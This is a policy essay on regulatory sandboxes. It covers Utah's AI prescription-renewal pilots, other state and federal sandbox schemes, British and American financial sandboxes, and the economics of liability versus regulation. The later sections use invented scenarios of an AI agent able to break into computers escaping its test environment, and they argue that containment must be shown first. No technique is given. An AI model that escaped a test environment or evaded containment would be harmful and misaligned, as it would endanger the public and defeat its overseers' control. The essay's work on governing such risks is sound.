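Doctronic is an online medical service whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The company and Utah signed their contract in October 2025, although the published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the contract, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action over unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal under the agreed procedure. The promise also covers doctors named on the prescriptions, if they rely on the AI and do not deal directly with the patient.

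The contract expressly preserves the legal remedies of users and third parties. Even a service that treats one patient at a time can harm other people. The permitted drugs include cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant that can cause drowsiness. If the AI wrongly renewed it and the patient fell asleep at the wheel and hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian could still sue Doctronic. The pedestrian would have to prove the claim, and the state would not contribute, because Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against the office and the division that arise from its work.

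One waiver could make it harder for patients to prove a claim. The contract exempts Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic agreed to log every decision so that reviewers could trace it, but it did not expressly promise patients access to the logs. Federal privacy law may entitle patients to some of the data. Otherwise, a patient might have to sue to learn what the AI asked and why it approved the drug.

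The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or handle controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose. Under the original plan, a doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review renewals after they reached the pharmacy. After that, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

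The state later tightened this plan. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must now complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, and the office must give its approval, before that group can move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. The phases determine how closely doctors supervise the AI but do not cap the number of patients.

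The permitted drugs also include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The worst plausible harm is therefore a patient's death after a renewal that a doctor would have refused. The AI relies largely on patients' reports and prescription records. Drug Topics (2026) points out that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A software fault could also repeat one mistake across many patients, but the mistake would affect only Utah residents who asked for a renewal and people near them, and a pharmacist would handle each prescription.

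Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, has asked who would be liable if a refill caused harm. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state answers that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but the contract does not allocate fault between the company that built the AI and a doctor who never saw the patient. Injured patients keep their claims but may have to fight over which defendant should pay.

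The main contract requires Doctronic to have "financial resources" but does not mention insurance. Doctronic did obtain malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The licensing board's objection was mainly about supervision. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. It has since begun consulting a working group of the board on new proposals. A *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the office also examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' electronic health records, which would give the AI more information than the patient's own account.

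### Doctronic's results

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The reported disagreements between the AI and the supervising doctors ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

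According to TechTarget's summary of the five-month results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have approved about 65 that a doctor wanted to look into further and referred about 87 unnecessarily.

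A request for more information does not mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone, but 91% is well below the 99.2% that Doctronic cited in its application. The 99.2% came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders, that measured agreement on treatment plans rather than on renewals. The pilot therefore gave the state better evidence than the company's study had. It also showed how the AI performed when a doctor reviewed its renewals before they reached the pharmacy, which is safer than the independent use that the later phases allow.

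### Pilots since Doctronic

Utah next signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. On 5 October 2026, the state announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Under all four agreements, the licensing division agrees not to enforce specified professional rules for the covered service. According to Holland & Knight, the three October agreements do not shield companies or clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care.

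| Company | What the AI may do | Main limits | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | No controlled drugs or antipsychotics; a clinician takes over at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy | Suicide after a missed warning sign |
| August AI | Renew drugs for stable adults | No new prescriptions or changes of dose; checks for drug interactions and suicidality | Death from a missed interaction |
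| Nolla Health | Assess acne from photographs and prescribe topical drugs | Adults only; no oral drugs; severe cases and pregnant patients excluded | A severe reaction, or a serious disease mistaken for acne |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems | Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase | Injury, or a serious illness left untreated |

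The newer agreements set clearer thresholds for reducing supervision. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla's AI needs 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stop", a condition that requires immediate referral to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have fallen short of either company's first threshold, although the three companies may count disagreements differently. Nolla's second condition is more useful for safety, because a dispute over a laboratory test lowers an agreement rate as much as a failure to notice that a patient is pregnant.

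The *Frequently Asked Questions* also state that, in the Nolla and Expect Fitness pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and that the report triggers a return to human review of every case. Outside firms and academic health organisations check the decision logs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's programme adds clearer liability provisions and third-party evaluation, which suggests that the state took some of the criticism of the Doctronic contract seriously.

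Insurance is now a stated condition too. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must either hold professional liability and malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself before it enrols a patient. It may not use its terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Self-insurance weakens the insurance requirement, though, because the company pays from its own funds, which may be gone by the time a patient wins in court. The office asks applicants for their insurance or liability policy, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, so it could require minimum coverage or a reserve.

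### Texas

Texas created its sandbox in H.B. 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the programme. A test may last up to 36 months, or longer for good cause. Applicants must assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and participants report to the department every quarter. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish a participant for breaking a law that the state has waived for it, but an injured person may still sue.

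Unlike Utah, Texas lists rules that its sandbox may never waive. These are the Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on developing AI with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. A similar list could in principle exclude the most dangerous tests. But the Texas prohibitions largely depend on the developer's intent, so they offer little protection against accidents in well-meant experiments.

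Delaware and Arizona also have AI sandboxes, and Arizona began with a financial one. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects that disputes like the one between Utah's policy office and its medical board may arise in all three states, because they have not settled who oversees clinical AI. A company could then get relief from one office before the experts in another had examined the danger.

### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

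State sandboxes cannot waive federal law. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would create a federal programme under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An AI company could apply to have a federal regulation that hindered it waived or modified. The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to a total of ten. If the responsible agency did not respond within 90 days, its consent would be presumed. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and has not become law.

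The bill would not give participants immunity from civil or criminal liability. This makes it similar to Article 57(12) of the AI Act and Utah's agreements, and different from bills that would shield developers from damages. But it reaches much further than Utah's agreements because federal regulations cover aircraft, medical devices and vehicles, whose failure can kill people who never chose to use them.

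Cruz argues that outdated rules hold American companies back in their competition with China, and that companies in a sandbox must still obey the law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the bill would let companies avoid safety rules and treat Americans as test subjects. Cruz is right that injured people would keep their legal claims, but Public Citizen's objection is strong where a company could never pay for the damage.

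The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally favours light regulation of AI. From that point of view, waiving a bad rule is better than enforcing it, but repealing it would be better still, because a sandbox lets officials choose which companies get relief while their competitors remain bound. That complaint is reasonable for rules on credit scoring or acne treatment. But if a rule guards against mass casualties, a narrow, supervised waiver is less dangerous than repeal.

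Presumed consent is the bill's weakest point where severe harm is possible, because agencies are most likely to miss a 90-day deadline when a product is new, the risk is hard to estimate and few officials understand it. The bill would grant relief by default in just those cases. In Utah, by contrast, no pilot can start until the agency head has signed. A deadline stops agencies from blocking an application by ignoring it, so Congress could keep the deadline for ordinary products and require express approval for any test that might kill people outside it.

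The ten-year maximum is also a problem because it gives a company time to build an entire business on a waiver. Withdrawing the waiver would then eliminate jobs and disrupt customers. Utah's three-year limit makes it easier to treat a waiver as a temporary test.

### Small trials and rare disasters

At least seven companies joined Utah's sandbox even though they remained liable for damage, which counters the worry that such liability will keep companies away. They had a strong reason to join, because without relief, what they wanted to do would have been illegal or legally risky. The EU's sandboxes may be less attractive because they don't waive the AI Act's requirements.

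The record cannot show that relief would be safe where harm could be catastrophic, because every known case involves limited harm. These products could cause a patient's death, or injure several patients through a faulty update, but none could plausibly start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. This is partly deliberate, as the *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the office becomes less willing to test as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. That principle is sound, but it is office policy rather than a statutory limit, and the office adds that it rules nothing out permanently.

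The pattern also reflects which companies need relief from state law. A start-up that wants its AI to renew prescriptions has to deal with licensing law, but a developer that tests a powerful model on its own computers seldom needs a state licence, so it has little to gain from a waiver.

Even a flawless record would be weak evidence about rare disasters. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent cases, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. If Legion completed its first 1,250 reviewed renewals without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. A regulator can accept that uncertainty for prescriptions because it can extend the trial, keep doctors involved and stop after the first bad case.

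A regulator cannot wait for a bad case to reveal a catastrophic risk, because the first one would be the catastrophe. The regulator would need some 300,000 clean tests to establish, with the same confidence, that the chance of a test releasing a destructive computer worm was no higher than one in 100,000. No sandbox could run that many, so it would have to base any decision to allow such a test on other evidence, such as proof that the system could not reach the internet.

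## What studies of financial sandboxes show

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for much longer than Utah has run its AI pilots, and economists have measured some of the results. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where the FCA opened its sandbox to applicants in June 2016. American regulators have made similar promises to financial firms, in one case without a small-scale trial.

### The British tools and their conditions

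The FCA's most used tool is the restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the activities and volumes in a firm's test plan. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the vast majority of the start-ups it accepted needed one.

Other tools deal with uncertainty about the rules. In individual guidance, the FCA explains how it interprets a rule for a particular test, and it will not act against a firm that follows the explanation. A waiver lets a firm depart from an FCA rule if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, as long as the waiver does not damage the FCA's objectives. The FCA cannot waive national or international law. Where neither tool fits, it can issue a "no enforcement action" letter, its version of the no-action letter.

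In its 2015 plan, the FCA said it would issue these letters only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements. A letter applies from its date until the test ends or the FCA closes it. The FCA still tells applicants that a letter covers only disciplinary action by the FCA and does not limit their liabilities to consumers, who can sue.

The 2015 plan acknowledged that letters, guidance and waivers might make it harder to claim for breach of statutory duty, which requires showing that the firm broke a regulatory rule. Negligence claims would still be possible. After a waiver, the national compensation scheme for customers of failed firms would pay only if the firm had broken the general law, for instance through negligence or misrepresentation.

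The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* also limit the tests themselves. A test should normally last three to six months, with a strict cap on its size, and every test plan needs an exit strategy. Retail customers should not bear the risks of a test, so they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and can claim on the compensation scheme if the firm fails. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their compensation, and the firm must tell them what they are giving up.

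The FCA decided against requiring every participant to cover all customer losses, because only larger firms could have afforded to take part. It required more safeguards from individual firms where the possible losses justified them. One firm promised that if it didn't sell a customer's home within 90 days, it would lend the customer 95% of the home's market value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold enough extra capital to fund the loans it might have to make. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the funds went missing. In a trial of automated financial advice, customers received a report at once but were told not to act on it until a qualified adviser had confirmed it was suitable.

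Many start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, which can owe far more than it has collected in premiums. The FCA did not waive those requirements, but the start-ups could sell policies as intermediaries, with an established insurer carrying the risk. This is probably the closest precedent in the British sandbox for a small AI company whose test could cause very large damage, and it suggests that such a company should find a financially stronger one to carry the risk.

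### Upstart's no-action letters

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator of consumer finance, issued its first no-action letter in September 2017 to Upstart, whose AI model uses information such as education and employment history to help banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. According to Upstart's *No-Action Letter Application* (2020), CFPB staff had "no present intent" to recommend action against the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart sent the regulator information about the model every quarter.

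The CFPB's no-action letter gave Upstart little legal protection. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Its First No-Action Letter* notes that the letter stated it was not a waiver or a safe harbour, and that the CFPB could revoke it at any time. It did not bind other agencies or private litigants, and it stated that no court should defer to it, according to LexBlog's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Alternative Credit Lending Platform* (2017). The letter therefore did not limit an applicant's right to sue if she believed that Upstart's model had discriminated against her.

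The CFPB issued Upstart a second letter in November 2020, with a 36-month term. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022), the CFPB now agreed not to act against Upstart for discrimination, or under its power to punish unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Upstart had to report significant changes to the model before making them. The CFPB could end the arrangement if the product did not perform as anticipated, including if consumer risks appeared that Upstart's application had not identified.

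Unlike an FCA letter, the CFPB's letter to Upstart protected a business that was already very large. The CFPB reported that banks made 1.3 million loans through Upstart in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. That total includes car loans, and the letter covered only unsecured lending, but no British sandbox test came close to that amount.

In April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of variables to the model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart wanted to respond quickly to changes in the market, so it asked the CFPB to end the letter early, and the CFPB did so in June. The CFPB had by then promised leniency for most of five years, but it stated in its termination order that it had never endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the discrimination law.

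Upstart gave up its protection because it valued speed more than the protection. A company that updates its AI model every few weeks would face the same choice, and a regulator that wanted to keep up would need far more staff than the CFPB assigned to one lender. The CFPB said that keeping the no-action letter in place responsibly would require more rigorous monitoring, which would take more time and resources.

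The CFPB has repeatedly changed its policy on no-action letters. Its 2019 *Final Policy on No-Action Letters* replaced a 2016 policy designed to produce only a few letters a year. The CFPB let the 2019 policy expire in September 2022, saying that it had not advanced innovation that benefited consumers and fell short on transparency, according to ICBA's *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022). The CFPB issued a third version in January 2025. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) explains that this version tried to fix perceived faults in the old one, including the lack of an expiry date and the advantage that a letter could give a single firm.

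That version lasted four months. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists it among the documents the CFPB withdrew in May 2025. The withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), but the CFPB does not appear to have issued a replacement. It has turned to general rules instead. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) describes one, due to take effect in July 2026, on disparate impact, meaning lending criteria that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Upstart had sought its letters largely because of doubt over the same discrimination law. A general rule reduces that doubt for every lender, so lenders do not need individual letters.

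### Arizona's caps

Arizona opened the first state financial sandbox in the United States in 2018, run by its attorney general. A company can test a product for up to two years without the state licence it would otherwise need. The statute limits a test to 10,000 customers, or 17,500 if the company shows it has adequate capital and risk controls. A company that transfers money may normally handle no more than $2,500 per transaction and $25,000 per customer. Every company in the sandbox must tell customers that the product may not work as intended, and that the company is not immune from civil liability for losses the product causes.

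These limits let an official calculate the worst case in advance. If a money-transfer company with 10,000 customers lost every dollar they were allowed to send, the total would be $250 million. That is far more than most start-ups could repay, so the caps alone do not ensure compensation, but the official knows how large a guarantee to ask for. Arizona's programme has been much smaller than Britain's, and its record provides little evidence of how often tests go wrong.

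### What sandboxes did for the firms

The FCA published its first results in 2017. It accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two cohorts, and 41 of those accepted had tested their products or were still testing them. Three-quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests. Of these firms, about 90% were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test.

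Those figures do not show that the sandbox caused the investment. The FCA had picked firms with a new product, a plausible benefit to consumers and enough preparation to run a test, and investors also like those qualities. The FCA has since become more selective, accepting roughly a dozen firms in 2025, an acceptance rate of 13%, according to its *Innovation Insights*.

Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche addressed this problem in a study for the Bank for International Settlements (2020), later published in the *Review of Finance*. Firms entered the British sandbox in successive cohorts, so the economists could compare, for example, a firm that entered in 2016 with one that would not enter until 2018. Since the FCA eventually chose both, the comparison removes much of the difference between firms that regulators accept and firms they reject. The economists also compared participants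 with similar firms that never joined.

They found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by 50%. The second figure is a relative increase, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given period would have a 15% chance after entry. The published version also found higher survival rates and more patenting. The effect on funding was stronger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. They concluded that the sandbox helped partly by giving investors better information and partly by reducing regulatory costs.

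This is good evidence that British sandbox firms found it easier to raise money, but it's less clear that the effect would be as large elsewhere. The study design also cannot fully account for timing. If a start-up applied to the sandbox just when it was ready to seek investors, some of the increase would have come anyway.

The study also measured the effect of the whole package, of which promises not to enforce rules were a small part. Most start-ups received a restricted licence, a case officer and the reputation that came with selection by the FCA. If investors responded mainly to the FCA's scrutiny, a sandbox without relief from fines might have attracted almost as much investment. Every firm in the study remained liable to its customers, so the results do not support the idea that a sandbox must protect firms from damages claims to attract investment.

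*Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (World Bank, 2020) counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. A review this broad can help compare designs, such as whom regulators admit and how long tests last. It cannot isolate the effect of a sandbox, because countries that create one often reform licensing, fund start-ups and seek foreign investors at the same time. It also has to rely heavily on regulators' accounts of their own programmes.

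### Whether customers were harmed

Neither of these studies measured losses to customers. The FCA reported in 2017 that every test met its standard safeguards and that one firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up, but it gave no count of complaints, refunds or losses. Even if none of the 41 tests seriously harmed anyone, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 7%, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to Utah's pilots.

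The best attempts to measure harm under regulatory relief concern Upstart, which held a no-action letter from the CFPB. In 2019, the CFPB published results from a comparison of Upstart's model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. The company ran the comparison itself and did not test whether another model could have achieved similar results with smaller differences between racial groups.

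For its report *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, looked for discrimination by requesting quotes through Upstart for hypothetical borrowers who were identical except for their university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A handful of hypothetical borrowers cannot establish how the model treated borrowers in general, but the result justified a proper audit.

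Upstart then agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending. The firm had access to Upstart's data and found a substantial gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It did not conclude that the model was unlawful, and its final report in 2024 recorded a disagreement with Upstart over whether a fairer alternative would be accurate enough. But the firm did the kind of detailed discrimination testing that the CFPB said it had not done. The two groups were able to press for the audit partly because the no-action letter bound only the CFPB.

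### Allen's objection

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has argued since *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that sandboxes are poorly suited to protecting financial stability. Sandbox regulators examine one firm and its customers, but a financial crisis can arise from the combined behavior of many firms. A product may also look safe in a small trial and become dangerous only after millions of people use it.

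Suppose that 500 people in a sandbox trial let an automated adviser invest £2,000 each. When prices fall, the adviser sells everything, but £1 million of sales does not affect the market. If five million people later used the same adviser to invest the same amount each, it would try to sell £10 billion of investments at once. Prices would fall further, which might prompt other automated advisers to sell as well. The trial would have correctly shown that 500 customers avoided losses, but it would have provided no evidence about the crash that wider use could cause.

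Allen also worries that a regulator that selects promising firms, helps them launch and cites their success as its own may become reluctant to notice their dangers. The FCA's decision not to require full compensation from every participant shows how this pressure can work. The agency weighed protecting customers against its duty to promote competition and the need to attract firms.

Defenders reply that the small scale of a test keeps the financial system safe, and the FCA's 2015 plan required the scale of testing to be limited for that reason. This answers the fear that a trial might itself cause a crisis, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a successful product is safe for the whole market. Christopher Woolard, then a senior FCA official, also insisted that the sandbox did not waive consumer protections, but the safeguards he described in Banking Exchange's *First comments on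 “sandbox” results* were for dealing with "consumers that are inside the test" if it went wrong.

A better reply is that regulators can use what they learn in a sandbox to write general rules. Wolf-Georg Ringe and Christopher Ruof (2020) defended a European sandbox for automated investment advice by arguing that firms and supervisors would learn from each other. The FCA has since set up tests for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, ahead of new rules for the industry. Latham & Watkins' *FCA Regulatory Sandboxes* reports that the FCA chose four firms in February 2026, including Revolut, a large financial app. The FCA's separate AI testing service is meant to provide insights into AI's effect on British financial markets, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Launches AI Testing and Sandbox*.

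By observing several firms together, a regulator can learn whether they rely on the same bank, data supplier or AI model, which a single trial would miss. The regulator could then simulate a sudden rush of withdrawals or sales, though the evidence about a crisis would come from the simulation rather than the trial. Allen's objection therefore still allows sandboxes for products that might one day threaten the financial system, as long as regulators don't treat a successful small trial as proof that the products won't do so.

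The small trial Allen described is harmless but uninformative. Some AI tests pose a worse problem, because a test of an AI agent that can attack computers might cause enormous damage even with only one user.

### Why the model worked for payments and loans

The British sandbox suited products whose failures cost money. If the FCA limits a start-up's test to transferring £200 each for 300 customers, the start-up can lose at most £60,000 of their money. Payment records show how much each customer lost, and the firm can repay them all in full if it has promised refunds and holds enough capital. The FCA did not have to know exactly how the technology might fail, because it had limited losses to an amount the firm could repay.

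Those conditions are absent or uncertain for the most dangerous AI tests:

| Condition | Small money-transfer trial | Computer worm that escapes a test | Engineered pathogen made with a model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are monetary | Yes | Partly; an attack on hospitals could kill people | No |
| The design of the test caps the loss | Yes, through limits on customers and payments | No, once the worm reaches outside networks | No, once the pathogen spreads |
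| Victims can trace the loss to the firm | Yes, from payment records | Sometimes, if investigators recover code or logs | Doubtful, because the pathogen may carry no sign of the model's role |
| The firm can repay the victims | Yes, with refund guarantees and enough capital | Only if total losses are small | No |

Many AI products fall between these cases. If a bank tests a credit-scoring model on 500 borrowers, all the conditions may hold, although discrimination is harder to detect and repair than a missing payment. If hundreds of lenders adopt the same model, the losses may still be traceable and mostly financial, but the limit of 500 borrowers no longer caps them. Relief granted for the test should then end, as it does under the FCA's letters, instead of continuing once the product reaches the mass market, as Upstart's did.

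Some of the missing conditions can be restored. A large company or an insurer could guarantee damages that a start-up could not pay, as established insurers did for the FCA's insurance start-ups. A sealed computer network might stop a worm from spreading. The FCA's 2015 plan proposed a similar "virtual sandbox" for finance, in which firms would test products on existing data without entering the real market. For an AI agent able to find flaws in its own test environment, the regulator would first need evidence that the agent could not get out.

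## What the economics of liability predicts

The FCA could relax its rules for small payment trials because it had limited the losses to amounts firms could repay. Economists who study accident law have explained more generally why such limits matter and when a regulator can waive a fine without making a firm less careful.

### How payments affect precautions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the economic theory of liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) describes an injurer who can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. If *x* is the spending, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, and *h* the harm it would cause, then the expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care minimizes that sum. Beyond that level, each extra dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

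A firm that cares only about money does a similar calculation, but counts its own expected payments instead of the harm. It takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than it saves in those payments. If the firm would have to pay for all the harm, its calculation matches society's, and it chooses the best level of care without a regulator ordering it to.

Under strict liability, a firm has reason to take care because it saves money with every accident it prevents. It also has reason to take care under negligence, the usual fault rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set that standard at the best level of care, the firm will meet it, because care costs less than damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites an American case from 1932 that used this reasoning. The court held that a tugboat should have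 carried a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it.

A court applying negligence to a novel AI system must work out which precautions were worth taking, and it may have little experience to go on. Under strict liability, it only has to establish the harm and who caused it. Negligence also does little to stop a firm from running a dangerous test too often, since a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

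Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation:

- **Knowledge.** If the firm understands the risk better than the regulator does, it can choose better precautions, which favours liability.
- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed the firm's assets, damages are too weak a threat, which favours regulation.
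- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims may never sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who harmed them, that also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with the accidents that happen, whereas a regulator must check many firms that would never have harmed anyone. This usually favours liability.

Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while the law should directly restrict activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Most sandboxes shift control from regulation towards liability, because they relax the regulator's penalties but leave damages claims in place. That is sensible when the operator of a test can pay damages and anyone harmed can sue.

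### A contained test

Suppose a company tests an AI assistant that pays invoices, and there is a 1% chance that the assistant will send $10 million to the wrong accounts and the money will be lost. The company can check the payments for $30,000, which halves the chance. (All the figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented.)

Without the check, the company's expected damages are 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. With it, they are $50,000. If the company can pay damages in full, it spends $30,000 to save $50,000, so liability alone is enough to make it check the payments, and it doesn't need a fine as a further incentive. The regulator can therefore waive the fine without putting anyone at greater risk, and the waiver may persuade the company to share what it learns.

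A start-up with only $2 million, however, would save money by skipping the check. It could never pay more than $2 million, so the check would reduce its expected payments by only $10,000, which is less than the check costs. The check is financially worthwhile only for a company with more than $6 million in assets.

Liability deters people less when the harm they might cause exceeds what they own, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. A $100,000 judgment is no worse for that person than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. That person also has little reason to insure against the full $100,000, since seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

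An authority can often solve the problem in a contained test by requiring insurance. For a year-long test, full cover would cost the start-up about $100,000 without the check and $50,000 with it, assuming the insurer adds nothing for its own costs. The start-up would then save $50,000 by spending $30,000 on the check, just as the larger company does. But this works only if the insurer can verify the check. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured start-up will have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can then leave people less safe than no insurance.

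Even a rich company may skip the check if its victims are unlikely to sue. If only half of the losses led to successful claims, the check would save the company $25,000, less than it costs. Misdirected payments leave records, so most victims would probably sue. But if a credit-scoring tool wrongly rejects someone, that person might never discover the mistake.

The company also has to estimate the danger correctly. If it believed the chance of failure was 0.5% rather than 1%, it would expect the check to save only $25,000 and would skip it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raises the concern that the companies most eager to release AI models will be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. A rule that requires the check protects people from an overconfident company, but the threat of damages may not.

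Before waiving fines for a contained test, a regulator should confirm that the firm can pay damages, that victims would find out what happened, and that someone outside the firm has reviewed its risk estimate.

### A catastrophic test

Suppose a large AI company tests an agent that can break into computers. There is a 0.1% chance that the agent will escape and do $1 trillion of damage. For $200 million, the company could halve that chance by running the test at an isolated site with dedicated hardware and staff. The company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt.

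| | Contained test | Catastrophic test |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| Chance without the precaution | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance with the precaution | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Cost of the precaution | $30,000 | $200 million |
| Fall in society's expected loss | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Most the company can pay | The full loss | $50 billion |
| Fall in the company's expected payments | $50,000 | $25 million |
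| Would liability alone induce the precaution? | Yes | No |

Using the isolated site costs $200 million and reduces society's expected loss by $500 million, so society is $300 million better off. But the company's expected payments fall by only $25 million, from $50 million to $25 million. If the company thinks only about money, it will not use the site.

Shavell described the same problem in 1986 with an electricity company whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars of damage. Because it had only $100 million in assets, the company might build the plant when it should not, or spend too little on making it safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the point to AI, arguing that tort law, under which people sue for accidental harm, cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent damage greater than the company is worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large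 harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to choose between them.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here, as Shavell found, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. If a court would treat the isolated site as proper care, using it would save the company its whole expected payment of $50 million, instead of half under strict liability, but that is still far less than the site's $200 million cost. The company would need assets of more than $200 billion to choose the site under negligence, and more than $400 billion under strict liability.

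A fine can close the gap. Suppose the law requires an isolated site, the penalty for not using one is $600 million, and the regulator has a 40% chance of detecting the violation. The expected fine is $240 million. Spending $200 million on the site now saves the company that amount plus $25 million in expected damages, a total of $265 million, so it uses the site. If the regulator waives the fine, the same spending saves only $25 million, and the company no longer has a financial incentive to use the site.

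Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily assess compliance whether or not harm has occurred. The regulator can therefore fine the company in the 99.9% of cases in which nothing goes wrong and the company still has money. A fine imposed only after the catastrophe would not deter the company, because the victims' claims would already have bankrupted it.

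An expected fine above $175 million would make the company use the site. The EU can fine model providers up to 3% of turnover, which could reach that level for the largest companies. California's maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53 is far too small to affect the decision, so waiving it would make almost no difference.

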